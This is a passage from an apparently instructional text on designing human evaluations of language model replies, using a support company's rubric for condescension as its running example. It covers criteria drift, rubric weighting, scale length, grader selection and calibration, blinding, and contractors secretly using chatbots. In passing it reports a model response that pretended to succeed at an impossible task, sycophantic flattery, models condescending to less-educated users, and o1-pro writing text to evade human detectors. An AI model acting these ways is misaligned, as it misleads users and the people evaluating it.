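A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), found the same drift in people who don't build software. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. They wrote criteria for answers to three questions in their field after seeing only the question, then revised them after reading three answers from different models.

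The specialists put their professional knowledge into the first set of criteria and added criteria about manner later. Dietitians, for instance, set limits for added sugar before they read any answers. None of their first criteria concerned encouragement or ease of understanding, but after reading they wrote an average of 0.8 criteria about encouragement and 4.2 about ease of understanding. People seem to think of tone once they have met it, which is useful to know when writing a rubric for qualities that are hard to express.

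But participants also built criteria around whatever the answers happened to contain. After reading an answer that opened by saying whether a cereal was a good choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should do so right away. Szymanski and colleagues worry that such criteria overfit, describing the sample rather than the quality. The design can't show exactly how much reading the answers contributed, because nobody tried the question a second time without reading them. Even so, the support team should write down what it already knows it wants before opening the first reply, and its sample should include replies from more than one source, such as both versions of the assistant and some good human employees.

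### Having a model write the draft

A language model can produce a tidy rubric in seconds, and a tired team will be tempted to use it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested what happens when people do. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses to the same instruction, and people wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no items for each instruction. On a random 100 pairs, two people had to say which response was better:

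| Who judged | With the human-written rubric | With a rubric written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

With the model-written rubrics, the two people did not do much better than guessing, which would give about 50%. One instruction asked for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which is impossible. The human-written rubric gave credit to the response that admitted this. The model-written rubric favoured the response that pretended to succeed, because its criteria included the use of particular programming libraries.

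The test didn't include judging the 100 pairs without a rubric, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from good rubrics helping and how much from bad ones misleading. The researchers also chose pairs in which the worse response tends to look better, for instance because it is longer or sounds more confident, so any rubric that rewards appearances fails badly. The models they tested were current in early 2026, and newer ones may write better rubrics.

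The people who wrote the good rubrics deliberately worked from the instruction alone, without seeing the responses, and their rubrics worked very well. This also seems to count against criteria drift, but I think the explanation is mostly the kind of quality involved. An instruction to write code or list three reasons already implies most of what a good response needs, whereas you can't tell from a customer's message about her password how a reply might insult her. The researchers also checked some of the rubrics against other responses, so the rubrics were not entirely blind. They acknowledge that yes-or-no items may miss nuance in subjective tasks such as creative writing.

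A model can still help by suggesting criteria. Eight of the nine participants in the EvalGen study were pleasantly surprised by the criteria it proposed, though they deleted some and added their own. Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with a fully automatic system on product descriptions. When people chose the criteria, four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the automatic system's nine checks caught 49%. Both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good ones.

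### One overall score or several

Besides respect, the support company wants replies to answer the question and to be reasonably warm. It could use a holistic rubric or an analytic one, or go further and split respect itself into yes-or-no questions.

The most detailed recent comparison is *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026). It measured how well model judges agree with people, not how well people grade. All the human scores came from existing datasets, and no person used any of the edited rubrics. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both old models by now.

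They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which checks, for every pair of texts, whether the person and the model ranked the same one higher. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if their rankings are unrelated, and −1 if they always disagree. The following figures are for outputs that people had judged on instruction following. Each row compares a model with people who used the same kind of rubric.

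| What the model received | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| A holistic rubric | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| A holistic rubric with three examples | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Yes-or-no questions, all at once | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Yes-or-no questions, one at a time | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| The same, with examples | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Splitting the judgement did not help here, and asking all the questions together worked very badly, with the models tending to answer "yes" to everything. Results on school essays were mixed. For one essay question, most separate criteria agreed with people better than the overall score did, but for two others most did not. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helps when the overall judgement is very complicated. On essays too, scoring one criterion at a time usually beat scoring them together, perhaps because a bad first impression no longer affected the other scores. Adding examples and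 context raised GPT-4o's agreement with people further.

One of their results uses only human grades. The same three experts gave each output an overall score and answered the yes-or-no questions about it. If the questions captured what the experts cared about, ranking outputs by the share of "yes" answers should nearly reproduce the ranking by overall score, but $\tau$ was only a little above 0.5. Some of the disagreement is noise, and some probably arises because a simple count weights every question equally.

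More detailed rubrics may also fail because graders don't use them as written. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* reduced several criteria to a few broad impressions, and they continued to differ after the researchers simplified the task. Even when they all gave the same score, they sometimes explained it differently. A team that pilots a rubric should therefore collect the reasoning behind each score, because graders can agree on a score while judging different things.

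For a quality like condescension, I would give respect a single score rather than divide it into smaller criteria. Sadler's argument that a list of criteria can leave out something real applies most strongly to a list of the parts of such a quality. Whether the response answers the question should have its own score.

### When the criteria disagree

Separate scores may not settle which of two answers is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria. A passes two of them, for naming two options and mentioning cost, and B passes the other two, for choosing one option and using at most 12 words.

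If the first two criteria carry a weight of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights swapped, B wins by the same margin. The rubric doesn't include weights, so two graders could agree on every criterion, apply the rubric correctly, and still name different winners.

It is possible to work out in advance when this will happen. Let $x_k$ be A's score minus B's on criterion $k$, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion, with all the weights adding up to 1. A's overall lead is $\sum_k w_k x_k$. If $W$ is the set of weightings that the rubric allows, the lead can lie anywhere in the range

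$$\left[\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k,\ \ \max_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k\right]$$

A wins if the whole range is above zero, and B wins if the whole range is below zero. If the range includes zero, the rubric does not determine a winner. This happens in the campus example, where the range between the two weightings is −0.40 to 0.40.

Limits on the weights can be enough to settle a case, even without exact values. Suppose two replies to the password customer answer her question equally well. On a scale from 0 to 1, reply A is more respectful by 0.5 and reply B is warmer by a full point. A's lead is $0.5\,w_{\text{respect}} - w_{\text{warmth}}$. The company says that respect must count for at least 0.5, answering the question for at least 0.2 and warmth for at least 0.1. The lead could then be as low as $0.25 - 0.3 = -0.05$ or as high as $0.35 - 0.1 = 0.25$, so either reply could win. If the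 company adds that warmth may count for at most 0.2, the lowest possible lead becomes $0.25 - 0.2 = 0.05$, and A wins under every weighting the company accepts.

Setting the limits means deciding what matters, and someone has to be willing to defend that decision. When managers can't say what the weights should be, they can judge a few pairs in which the criteria conflict, and the company can work out which weights fit their choices. Pan and colleagues tried this with existing judgements from 80 people, using up to four such pairs from each. For 78 of them, some set of weights fitted all their choices. Those weights settled another 110 of 4,847 comparisons, but weights based on so few pairs are rather unreliable. The person had named a clear winner in 106 of the newly settled comparisons, and the weights favoured the other option in 16 of these (15%). Where no criteria conflicted, such disagreements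 occurred less than 1% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to ask for a separate overall score. Both human datasets that Pan and colleagues analysed include one. In the larger, HUMAINE, people compared models on four criteria and also named an overall winner. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons, one side was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so no weights were needed to pick the better side. Some of this may be the halo effect, in which a grader who likes a reply marks it up on everything. The overall score matters mainly in the other 22%. I'd have graders give it first, because they may otherwise just average their criterion scores.

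The company can also leave some comparisons undecided and report how many, though this is unpopular. If graders or model judges must always name a winner, they will apply their own weighting, and often nobody will know what it was. Pan and colleagues found that when the instructions didn't settle the trade-off, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicting presentations and gave no reason for its weighting in 119 of those.

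### How many points

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reviews survey research and finds that the number of points on a scale changes the measurement, but that the findings are inconclusive on whether more points are better. The labels also affect people's answers. In one study, numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 moved answers towards the positive end.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. As a panel, the students were highly reliable on all three. They agreed most with model judges on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, though the best scale differed between types of task. This is weaker evidence for short scales than it looks, because the students could use fractions to make fine distinctions even on the 0–5 scale. Averaging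 twelve people's scores also hides much of the individual inconsistency that a panel of three would show.

For a quality like tone, I think a scale should have as many points as graders can tell apart. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) ran two paid pilots before collecting judgements on thousands of turns of dialogue for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. Graders compared a model's turn with a human writer's. A five-point scale worked for similarity of content, but participants found it confusing for similarity of style, so the researchers cut the style scale to three points. They also tried asking which of two turns was more reasonable, but people struggled to rank two turns that both made sense, so that question became a plain yes or no. The paper doesn't report how much each change improved agreement.

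The support team can check this in its own pilot. Three graders use the second draft on 30 new replies and give different scores to 14 of them. In 11 of those 14, they disagree between 4 and 5 or between 1 and 2, as they did over the password reply. The graders evidently see three levels of condescension and choose at random between the two scores at each end, so the team moves to a three-point scale.

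A shorter scale loses some information. If every reply from both versions scored a 3, the company would need a finer scale or a direct comparison of replies to tell the versions apart.

### Definitions and anchor examples

The descriptions of each score are not enough on their own, so the team now attaches anchor examples to them. The benefit seems to depend on what graders already know. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wu and Quinn in which concrete examples made people more accurate specifically when they lacked knowledge of the task. An example of a locked account may therefore help a newcomer much more than an experienced support worker.

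More examples are not always better. When Huynh and colleagues cut the example essays in a holistic rubric from between 10 and 18 down to three, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell slightly on two essay questions and rose slightly on the third. Only the examples for the first two questions came with explanations of their scores, and the researchers think these explanations may have mattered more than the scores. Examples also helped GPT-4o more on the essays than on yes-or-no questions about following instructions. The essay examples answered the same question as the text being scored, while the instruction-following examples came from other tasks. Both findings concern models, but they fit common sense about people, since a grader who sees only an example's score has to guess which feature earned it.

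If the only anchor for the lowest score contains an analogy about a front door, graders may wrongly guess that the analogy is the reason for the score and start looking for analogies. The team therefore chooses two anchors for each score that differ in wording and subject, and writes a one-sentence explanation under each. It takes some of these anchors from the eight replies that nobody could place at the start, because typical examples don't help much with borderline replies.

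Here is the final rubric, with one of the two anchors for each score:

| Score | Given what the customer has said and shown, does the reply treat her as a capable adult? | Anchor example and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes. It starts from what she knows or has tried. Slow, simple steps are fine if she asked for them. Ignore a stray phrase that you noticed only because you were looking for one. | "You've reset it twice, so the password isn't the cause. Your account is locked and will reopen at 3 p.m." It makes use of what she said. |
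| 2 | Mostly. There is one clear lapse: it explains one thing she plainly knows, or reassures or praises her once when she hasn't asked for it. | "Well done for finding the settings menu! The export button is at the bottom of that page." The praise would suit a child, but the rest is fine. |
| 1 | No. The lapses recur or set the tone of the whole reply, or a phrase implies that she may not cope, however friendly it sounds. | The password reply. It explains what a password is, sends her back to a step she has tried, and says "Once you've managed that". |

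Two notes follow the table. Under the first, graders leave correctness, rudeness and length out of this score. The second reads: "If a reply feels patronising and nothing here explains why, give the score that feels right and tick *not covered*." This note is there because the rubric doesn't fully define the quality. The team can also study the ticked replies when it next revises the rubric. If there are many, and graders tick the same ones, the rubric is missing something that people can see.

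### Freezing the rubric and regrading

Once a pilot round turns up nothing the team wants to change, the team gives the rubric a version number and stops editing it until the comparison is over, so that every reply is scored by the same standard. The team lists any good ideas that come up during the comparison for the next version.

The team now has to discard every score from an earlier draft, including the 2 for the password reply. Converting the old scores by formula, turning 1 and 2 into 1, 3 into 2, and 4 and 5 into 3, won't work because the descriptions changed as well as the numbers. A single unwanted "Well done" might have been a 4 under the second draft and is now a 2. Someone has to read and score the replies again without seeing the old scores, or he may protect his earlier grades, as the EvalGen participant did. The replies that shaped the rubric can stay in the comparison between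 the two versions of the assistant, but the team needs fresh ones to test how well the rubric works.

Graders' scores can change over time even when the rubric's wording stays the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, a median of 23 days apart, without telling them they would see it again. The reliability of the overall score was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Scores on separate criteria were no more reliable, ranging from 0.28 for clarity to 0.63 for acceptability, although the comparison is rough because these used shorter scales and a different statistic. The researchers' scores changed even though the importance they attached to each criterion stayed about the same.

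On the overall scale of 0 to 10, the typical error of a single rating was 1.585 points. For one person's change of score to count as a real change of mind with 95% confidence, it would have to exceed

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.585 \approx 4.4 \text{ points},$$

where the $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both ratings contain error. That is nearly half the scale. Averages over many people are much steadier, but they can mislead too. Between the two rounds, the researchers tuned a system that selects AI-generated ideas to match the first ratings. The second batch of ideas then seemed better, until they allowed for the change in ratings of the idea that had stayed the same.

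The support company would make the same mistake if it scored the old assistant in March and the new one in June. Graders who had become slightly more lenient by June would make the new version look more respectful. The company should mix replies from both versions in every batch and include the same ten or so control replies each time to see whether their scores have changed.

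## Choosing and preparing the graders

The support company has frozen its rubric and now needs people to apply it. A support worker who has explained passwords many times may see nothing wrong with the front-door analogy, while a customer who has just lost access to her account may find it insulting, even if both follow the rubric faithfully. The company's choice of graders therefore partly determines what counts as "condescending".

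### Two panels, opposite verdicts

Experiments on fiction show how much the choice of graders can matter. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compare pairs of short literary passages. In each pair, one passage was by a trained writer and the other by an AI model, both imitating the same well-known author, and nobody knew which was which.

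When models worked from instructions and sample passages, the trained writers chose the AI passage over the human one as better written about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%, so the choice of graders changed which passages were preferred. These shares are calculated from odds ratios of 0.13 for the trained writers and 1.82 for the general readers. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. Because one passage in each pair always wins, the ratio equals $(p/(1-p))^2$, where $p$ is the share of choices that went to the AI.

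The trained writers agreed with one another moderately well (a kappa of 0.41), and the general readers hardly at all (0.08). Even so, the general readers leaned towards the AI too consistently over thousands of choices for their answers to be pure noise. The gap between the panels also depended on the text. After the researchers trained GPT-4o further on each author's books, both groups preferred the AI. The trained writers chose it 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. All the models date from 2024.

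*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the reasons judges gave in what appears to be the same experiment. Lay judges mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and the effect of particular images. Both groups were asked which passage was better written, but they understood the question differently.

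Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar split in five older datasets, with 101 readers and 1,471 stories. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict preferences from 17 measurable features, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most. One group, mainly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, and the other, mainly experts, to how themes and emotions developed. This is weaker evidence than the blind comparison, because the experts and non-experts mostly came from different datasets and had answered different questions about different stories.

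A detailed rubric would probably narrow such gaps by giving all graders the same things to look for, but it can't close them for a quality that the rubric mentions without fully describing.

### Crowd workers

Crowd workers take on small paid tasks through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A company can hire hundreds of them in an afternoon, but their grades are mostly hurried first impressions from people it doesn't know.

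*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) is the classic warning about using crowd workers as graders. The study used 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories soon wandered off the subject. Three crowd workers and three English teachers rated each story from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The crowd ratings of the human stories are given as ranges because the researchers repeated that task on three days with different workers.

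| Raters | Coherence (human / GPT-2) | Relevance (human / GPT-2) | Likability (human / GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one kind of story each | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 |
| Crowd workers, both kinds side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

Crowd workers who saw only human stories or only GPT-2 stories gave the two kinds similar scores, and on some days no difference was visible. Workers did much better when they saw a human story next to the GPT-2 one, because they could compare them. Many also barely read the stories. About 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task, and one worker's median was 13 seconds, a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. These workers had already passed the usual filters, such as a record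 of 1,000 approved tasks.

Brief training doesn't help graders much. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues gave 780 crowd workers five texts each and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written texts came from GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from the newer GPT-3. They often cited the same feature, such as a spelling mistake or a formal tone, as evidence for opposite conclusions.

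Clark and colleagues then tried three short kinds of training on new workers. Written advice raised accuracy to 52%, three practice texts with explained answers raised it to 55%, and practice on pairs of human and machine texts raised it to 53%. Only the three practice texts made a statistically significant difference. Workers who trained on them were still not good judges, but their attention had evidently shifted, since the share of their reasons that concerned content rather than form or beliefs about machines doubled from 25% to 50%.

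Both studies used models that are now very old, and telling who wrote a text is a different task from judging its quality. The findings about how the workers read still apply, though. Someone who skims the customer's message will spot an openly rude reply but often miss a condescending one. Crowd workers are most suitable when the texts are short, the question is plain and the company can show two outputs together. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, they judge some qualities of a text well but find others, including usefulness, very hard to assess.

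### Subject experts

The teachers in Karpinska's experiment rated the human and GPT-2 stories differently without seeing them side by side. They had rated all the human stories first, so the order might have influenced them. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) had other teachers start with the GPT-2 stories, and those teachers also preferred the human ones on everything except grammar.

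Yet the teachers agreed no better than chance about how likable a story was. Their profession had given them a common idea of coherence and relevance, but apparently not of likability. The creative writers in Chakrabarty's experiment did agree fairly well about quality, perhaps because their programmes had taught them to read in similar ways. Hiring experts produces agreement only where their training covers the quality being graded, so a company should check what its experts were trained in.

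Sometimes the relevant expertise comes from experience outside any profession. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested how well people could spot machine-written text among 300 non-fiction articles, half of them by models such as GPT-4o and o1-pro. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch, but also mislabeled about half of the human ones as AI-written. Five people who used the models for writing all the time caught 93% and mislabeled only about 4% of the human articles. The first group was nearly as confident as the second. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong once. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were correct.

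The frequent users could name much of what they noticed:

| Cue | Share of their explanations that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial" | 53% |
| Sentence structure, such as constant lists of three | 36% |
| Grammar and punctuation, often too perfect | 25% |
| Originality, or the lack of it | 24% |
| Quotations in which everyone sounds alike | 22% |
| Clarity and flow | 20% |

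The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words the models overused. The five frequent users relied on different cues. Only one noticed the invented names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles contained someone named Emily or Sarah. This is a good reason to have several graders even when each is excellent.

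Russell and colleagues turned these cues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader who used it. The majority vote of the five people still sorted all 60 articles in that batch correctly, although one of the five missed every AI article. GPT-4o, given the guidebook, caught only one of the 30 AI articles. The five people evidently noticed more than GPT-4o could learn from a list, though articles written to evade the list are a harsh test of it. Five people is also a tiny group, and newer models write differently.

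Experts fit when a judgement needs knowledge that customers lack, such as whether the advice in a reply is correct. But they have to imagine how a reply strikes someone who knows less than they do. For condescension, the most useful expert may be someone who has spent years handling complaints about it, or who teaches adults to read, rather than a network engineer whose expertise is in locked accounts.

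### Members of the intended audience

Customers can say whether the company's replies make them feel stupid, while other graders have to imagine it. Customers' reactions are the closest thing to a direct measurement, and no expert can overrule a customer who says she felt insulted. But customers can't tell whether a confident reply is wrong, and they may enjoy flattery, as users of GPT-4o did. They should therefore score respect and leave correctness to the support staff.

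It is better to show customers real replies and ask how the tone comes across than to ask them in advance what tone they want. In a study by Szymanski and colleagues, professionals and people who had used their services wrote criteria for AI answers. Before reading any answers, the users asked for clear layout, which none of the dietitians or teachers mentioned at that stage. But the users wrote fewer criteria about support and encouragement than the professionals did. In mathematics, teachers wrote an average of 0.8 such criteria before reading the answers and 1.4 after, while former students wrote 0.2 and 0.8. With only five people in each group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who would resent a patronising answer may not think to forbid one.

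"Customers" is also too broad a description of a panel. In research reported by MIT News, the models studied were more condescending to people with little formal education or weak English, and a panel of volunteers who enjoy surveys may include no such people. The company should deliberately recruit some and look at their scores separately before averaging. If the only four customers with weak English on a panel of twenty find a reply insulting, the average can still be near the top of the scale and hide the problem.

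### One person who owns the standard

A company can let one person's taste set the standard for its assistant's voice, as a magazine does with its editor. If that person is the head of support, her scores measure whether she would be willing to send a reply. That is a legitimate thing to measure, especially for qualities like good taste, where averaging many opinions may favour inoffensive replies.

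The arrangement is also fast. Two teachers in Karpinska's study met to discuss 60 of the stories they had disagreed about most, leaving out likability. They reached a consensus on about 80%, and the remaining disagreements arose because one teacher was stricter than the other. Discussion can't show which degree of strictness is correct, so someone has to choose one.

But the company has no other grader's scores to show when her standard drifts, and nobody knows what it will do when she leaves. She may also misjudge how customers will react to a reply. The company can check this by having her and a group of customers score the same fifty replies separately. If she passes replies that customers find patronising, her scores measure house style, and the company should label them that way. A single owner suits a small team early in a product's development, or a larger panel that needs someone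 to settle what the rubric means.

The support company uses a mix of graders to compare the two versions of its assistant. Twelve recent customers, including four with limited English, score the replies for respect. Two support workers score whether the replies answer the question. The head of support answers queries about the rubric but does not score, because she commissioned the new version and wants it to win.

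### Instructions and calibration

The graders first read the rubric and its anchor examples, and the company also tells them to read the customer's message before the reply. It doesn't tell them that it is checking a new version for condescension, because graders who know what someone hopes or fears tend to find it.

The graders then hold a calibration session, in which they score the same outputs and compare their results. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories before their ratings settled, so the company uses 20 replies and discards the scores. Graders score the first five alone, then reveal their scores at the same time so that nobody can copy the most confident person. They discuss the replies they scored differently, then repeat the process with the next five.

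In these discussions, graders usually turn out to disagree for different reasons. One has missed a line in which the customer said she was new to computers, and changes his score when someone points it out. Another has been marking replies down for being too short, though the rubric tells her to ignore length. A third understands the rubric but still feels patronised by "Great question!" when the others don't.

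The trainer should use the session to correct the first two graders and leave the third alone. It makes sense for expert graders to argue until they share a standard, but when the graders are customers, the company is paying partly to learn how their reactions differ. If the trainer persuades the third grader that "Great question!" is harmless, the graders will agree more, but the company won't learn that the phrase bothers some customers.

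### A qualifying test

After calibration, each grader scores ten new replies to which the team's answer is clear. Suppose the pass mark is eight. On the three-point scale, someone choosing at random is right a third of the time and passes with a probability of

$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}\cdot 2^2+\binom{10}{9}\cdot 2+1}{3^{10}} = \frac{201}{59{,}049} \approx 0.3\%.$$

A grader who agrees with the team 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, and one who agrees 70% of the time has a 38% chance. The test therefore keeps out almost all guessers, but it is too short to separate decent graders from good ones, so the company should offer a second attempt with different replies.

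A test also selects people who think like whoever wrote it. To test the customers, the company uses only replies that nobody could reasonably misjudge, such as one that calls the customer slow, so that people fail because of inattention and not unusual taste. In *TuringAdvice* (2020), crowd workers who compared advice from models and people took a qualifying exam and received feedback as they worked. If the graders' own reactions are being measured, such feedback should also correct only clear mistakes.

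### Blinding, order and repeats

Graders should not know which version wrote a reply. Chakrabarty and Dhillon did not tell their judges whether a passage came from a person or an AI, because earlier research had found that people judge writing differently if they believe an AI wrote it. They also kept writers from judging their own passages. Even without labels, graders may be able to tell the versions apart, for example if one ends every reply with the same cheerful line. At the end of the job, the company can ask graders whether they noticed two kinds of reply and, if so, which they thought was newer. The blinding failed if most of them guess correctly.

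Each batch mixes replies from both versions, and each grader gets them in a different random order, so that tiredness affects both versions about equally. The teachers rated one kind of story at a time and had to readjust their scale when they moved on to the GPT-2 stories, which were worse.

Some replies should appear twice, well apart, to check whether the grader gives them the same score. When the two teachers in Karpinska's study rescored the disputed stories without seeing their earlier ratings, one of them gave a different score in about 20% of cases. Those were the hardest stories, and even careful graders sometimes change their minds about borderline replies. The company therefore repeats five clear replies in every fifty, as well as a few borderline ones. Changing a clear 1 to a 3 suggests that the grader has stopped reading, while changing a borderline 2 to a 1 mostly shows that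 the reply is hard to score. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), a paper on generating text, used a cruder check for the same purpose, putting an attention check in every crowd worker task and discarding the responses that failed it.

Sessions need a limit, though none of these studies tested what it should be. Chakrabarty and Dhillon gave out passages in batches of ten pairs and asked for a written reason for each choice. The teachers took 70 to 87 seconds to grade a story of up to 150 words. At that pace, forty replies take about 50 minutes, which seems enough for one sitting. Karpinska and colleagues recommend capping the number of items per worker, because otherwise a few very fast workers supply most of the ratings. They also advise measuring the time between submissions, because the platform's clock keeps running on tasks that workers have opened but not started.

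A tight maximum time encourages the skimming that a minimum time protects against. In an account published by The Spinoff, a paid grader of AI outputs describes submitting work with less than a minute left, afraid of losing hours of pay. A supervisor told the grader that their work was high quality but too slow. When a company pushes its graders this way, they may look for a faster method.

### Graders who use AI

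The obvious way for graders to work faster is to paste the task into a chatbot. This is worse than ordinary carelessness if the company hired people because it doubted a model's judgement, since the scores it pays for then come from a model anyway. If the company later uses those scores to check a model judge, it may find excellent agreement and conclude that the model judges like a person.

Two reports by the journalist Joseph Cox for the news site 404 Media are the best public evidence that a leading AI company currently uses large-scale human grading for qualities that are hard to put into words. The first, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026), draws on leaked documents to describe how hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. One guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and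 appropriately warm", and documents show contractors training the model to be less sycophantic.

Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost this kind of work for using AI. Cox spoke to three contractors and saw internal documents. According to one of them, projects can include more than ten thousand people. Two of the three contractors said companies had removed people for using AI, and one contractor admitted to doing so and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. The report shows that the problem exists and that the companies know about it, but not how common it is. One contractor spoke of "tons" of people in a group of thousands, but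 nobody has published a count or measured the effect on the models.

Reviewers check the contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously quick completion. An internal document forbids them to use automatic detectors, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions, since contractors who know the signs can hide them. This is a sensible security measure, but it leaves wrongly accused contractors with no way to defend themselves.

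False accusations are a risk. Suppose that 10 of 100 graders use AI, and that reviewers are as good as the frequent ChatGPT users in Russell's first experiment. They would catch about 9 of the 10 and wrongly accuse 3 or 4 of the other 90, so more than a quarter of the accusations would be false. Reviewers who did only as well as the inexperienced readers would catch about 6 and wrongly accuse 46 or 47. Those readers had whole articles to examine, but a grader may write only a one-line comment or give a score alone, which has no writing style to examine.

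Hidden repeats and attention checks won't help much either, because a chatbot given the rubric will usually pass them. They do catch people who have stopped paying attention, and they work against people like another contractor Cox interviewed, who claimed to choose replies at random or to pick the worst one on purpose.

The support company can instead have a few popular chatbots score the replies with its rubric and check whether any grader's scores follow one chatbot's unusually closely, particularly on replies where the other graders disagree with the chatbot. Close agreement isn't proof that the grader used a chatbot, so the company can then hold a short call in which the grader scores five new replies aloud and explains each score. Someone who has been doing the grading themselves will find this easy. If doubts remain, the company can drop that grader's scores from the comparison without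 accusing anyone.

Preventing graders from using AI is easier than detecting it. The company tells graders at the start that it wants their own opinions and can get a chatbot's for itself. It also keeps the batches short and pays for the time that careful reading takes. The contractor who admitted using AI told Cox that the work had brought no joy and no sense of contributing to society. For the most important comparisons, graders can work in supervised sessions. OpenAI bars its reviewers from using even Grammarly or AI translation, but a total ban on software may be too strict for the company, because the graders it most needs to keep are customers with limited English. It lets them write their reasons in their own language and has someone translate the comments afterwards.

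## Scoring one output or comparing two

Even a well-prepared grader can hesitate between giving a reply a 2 and a 3, and on a five-point scale she may not be able to say what a 4 means. But if she sees the password reply next to one that begins "Your account is locked and will reopen at 3 p.m.", she knows straight away which is more condescending.

To score a reply for condescension, a grader must judge how condescending it is and remember where one score ends and the next begins. Two graders who react to a reply in the same way can still set those boundaries in different places, and one grader can shift them within a week. A pairwise comparison doesn't use the boundaries. A grader who judges tone harshly is harsh on both replies, so her harshness mostly cancels out. Seeing two texts together can also make differences easier to notice, as it did for Karpinska's crowd workers.

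### Thurstone's law

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) set out the theory behind such comparisons. Psychologists had long asked people which of two weights felt heavier, and Thurstone extended the method to things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of an English composition. People have to know which attribute they are judging, but it can be anything they can think of in terms of "more" or "less", without further definition.

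Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same essay strikes the same reader as a little better on some days than on others. He defined his scale so that these reactions form a bell curve around the most common one. If two essays are close together on the scale, their curves overlap a lot and the reader will often prefer the weaker essay. If they are far apart, she rarely will. The proportion of times she chooses each essay therefore measures the distance between them. In the simplest version of the law, every essay's curve has the same width and the reactions to the two essays are unrelated, which gives

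$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\; x_{12}.$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the essays' positions, and $x_{12}$ is the point on a standard bell curve where the area below it equals the proportion of choices for the first essay. $x_{12}$ is 0 when the first essay wins 50% of the time, 0.52 at 70% and 1.28 at 90%. An essay that wins 70% of the time is therefore ahead by about 0.74 times the standard deviation of the reactions to a single essay.

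Thurstone was less sure about combining the choices of many people, which he thought was safe unless prejudices for or against particular elements split the group. This could easily happen with tone. Suppose half the customers find "I completely understand how confusing this must be for you!" kind, and the other half find it insulting. Replies with and without the phrase would each win about half their comparisons, and the scale would put them in the same place, although no customer thinks they are equally condescending. An even result can mean that people see no difference or that they see opposite ones, so the company should check how different groups of customers voted before combining their votes.

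### Turning wins into scores

Most researchers now use the Bradley-Terry model, which replaces Thurstone's bell curve with a very similar curve that is easier to calculate. The model gives each item $i$ a score $\beta_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

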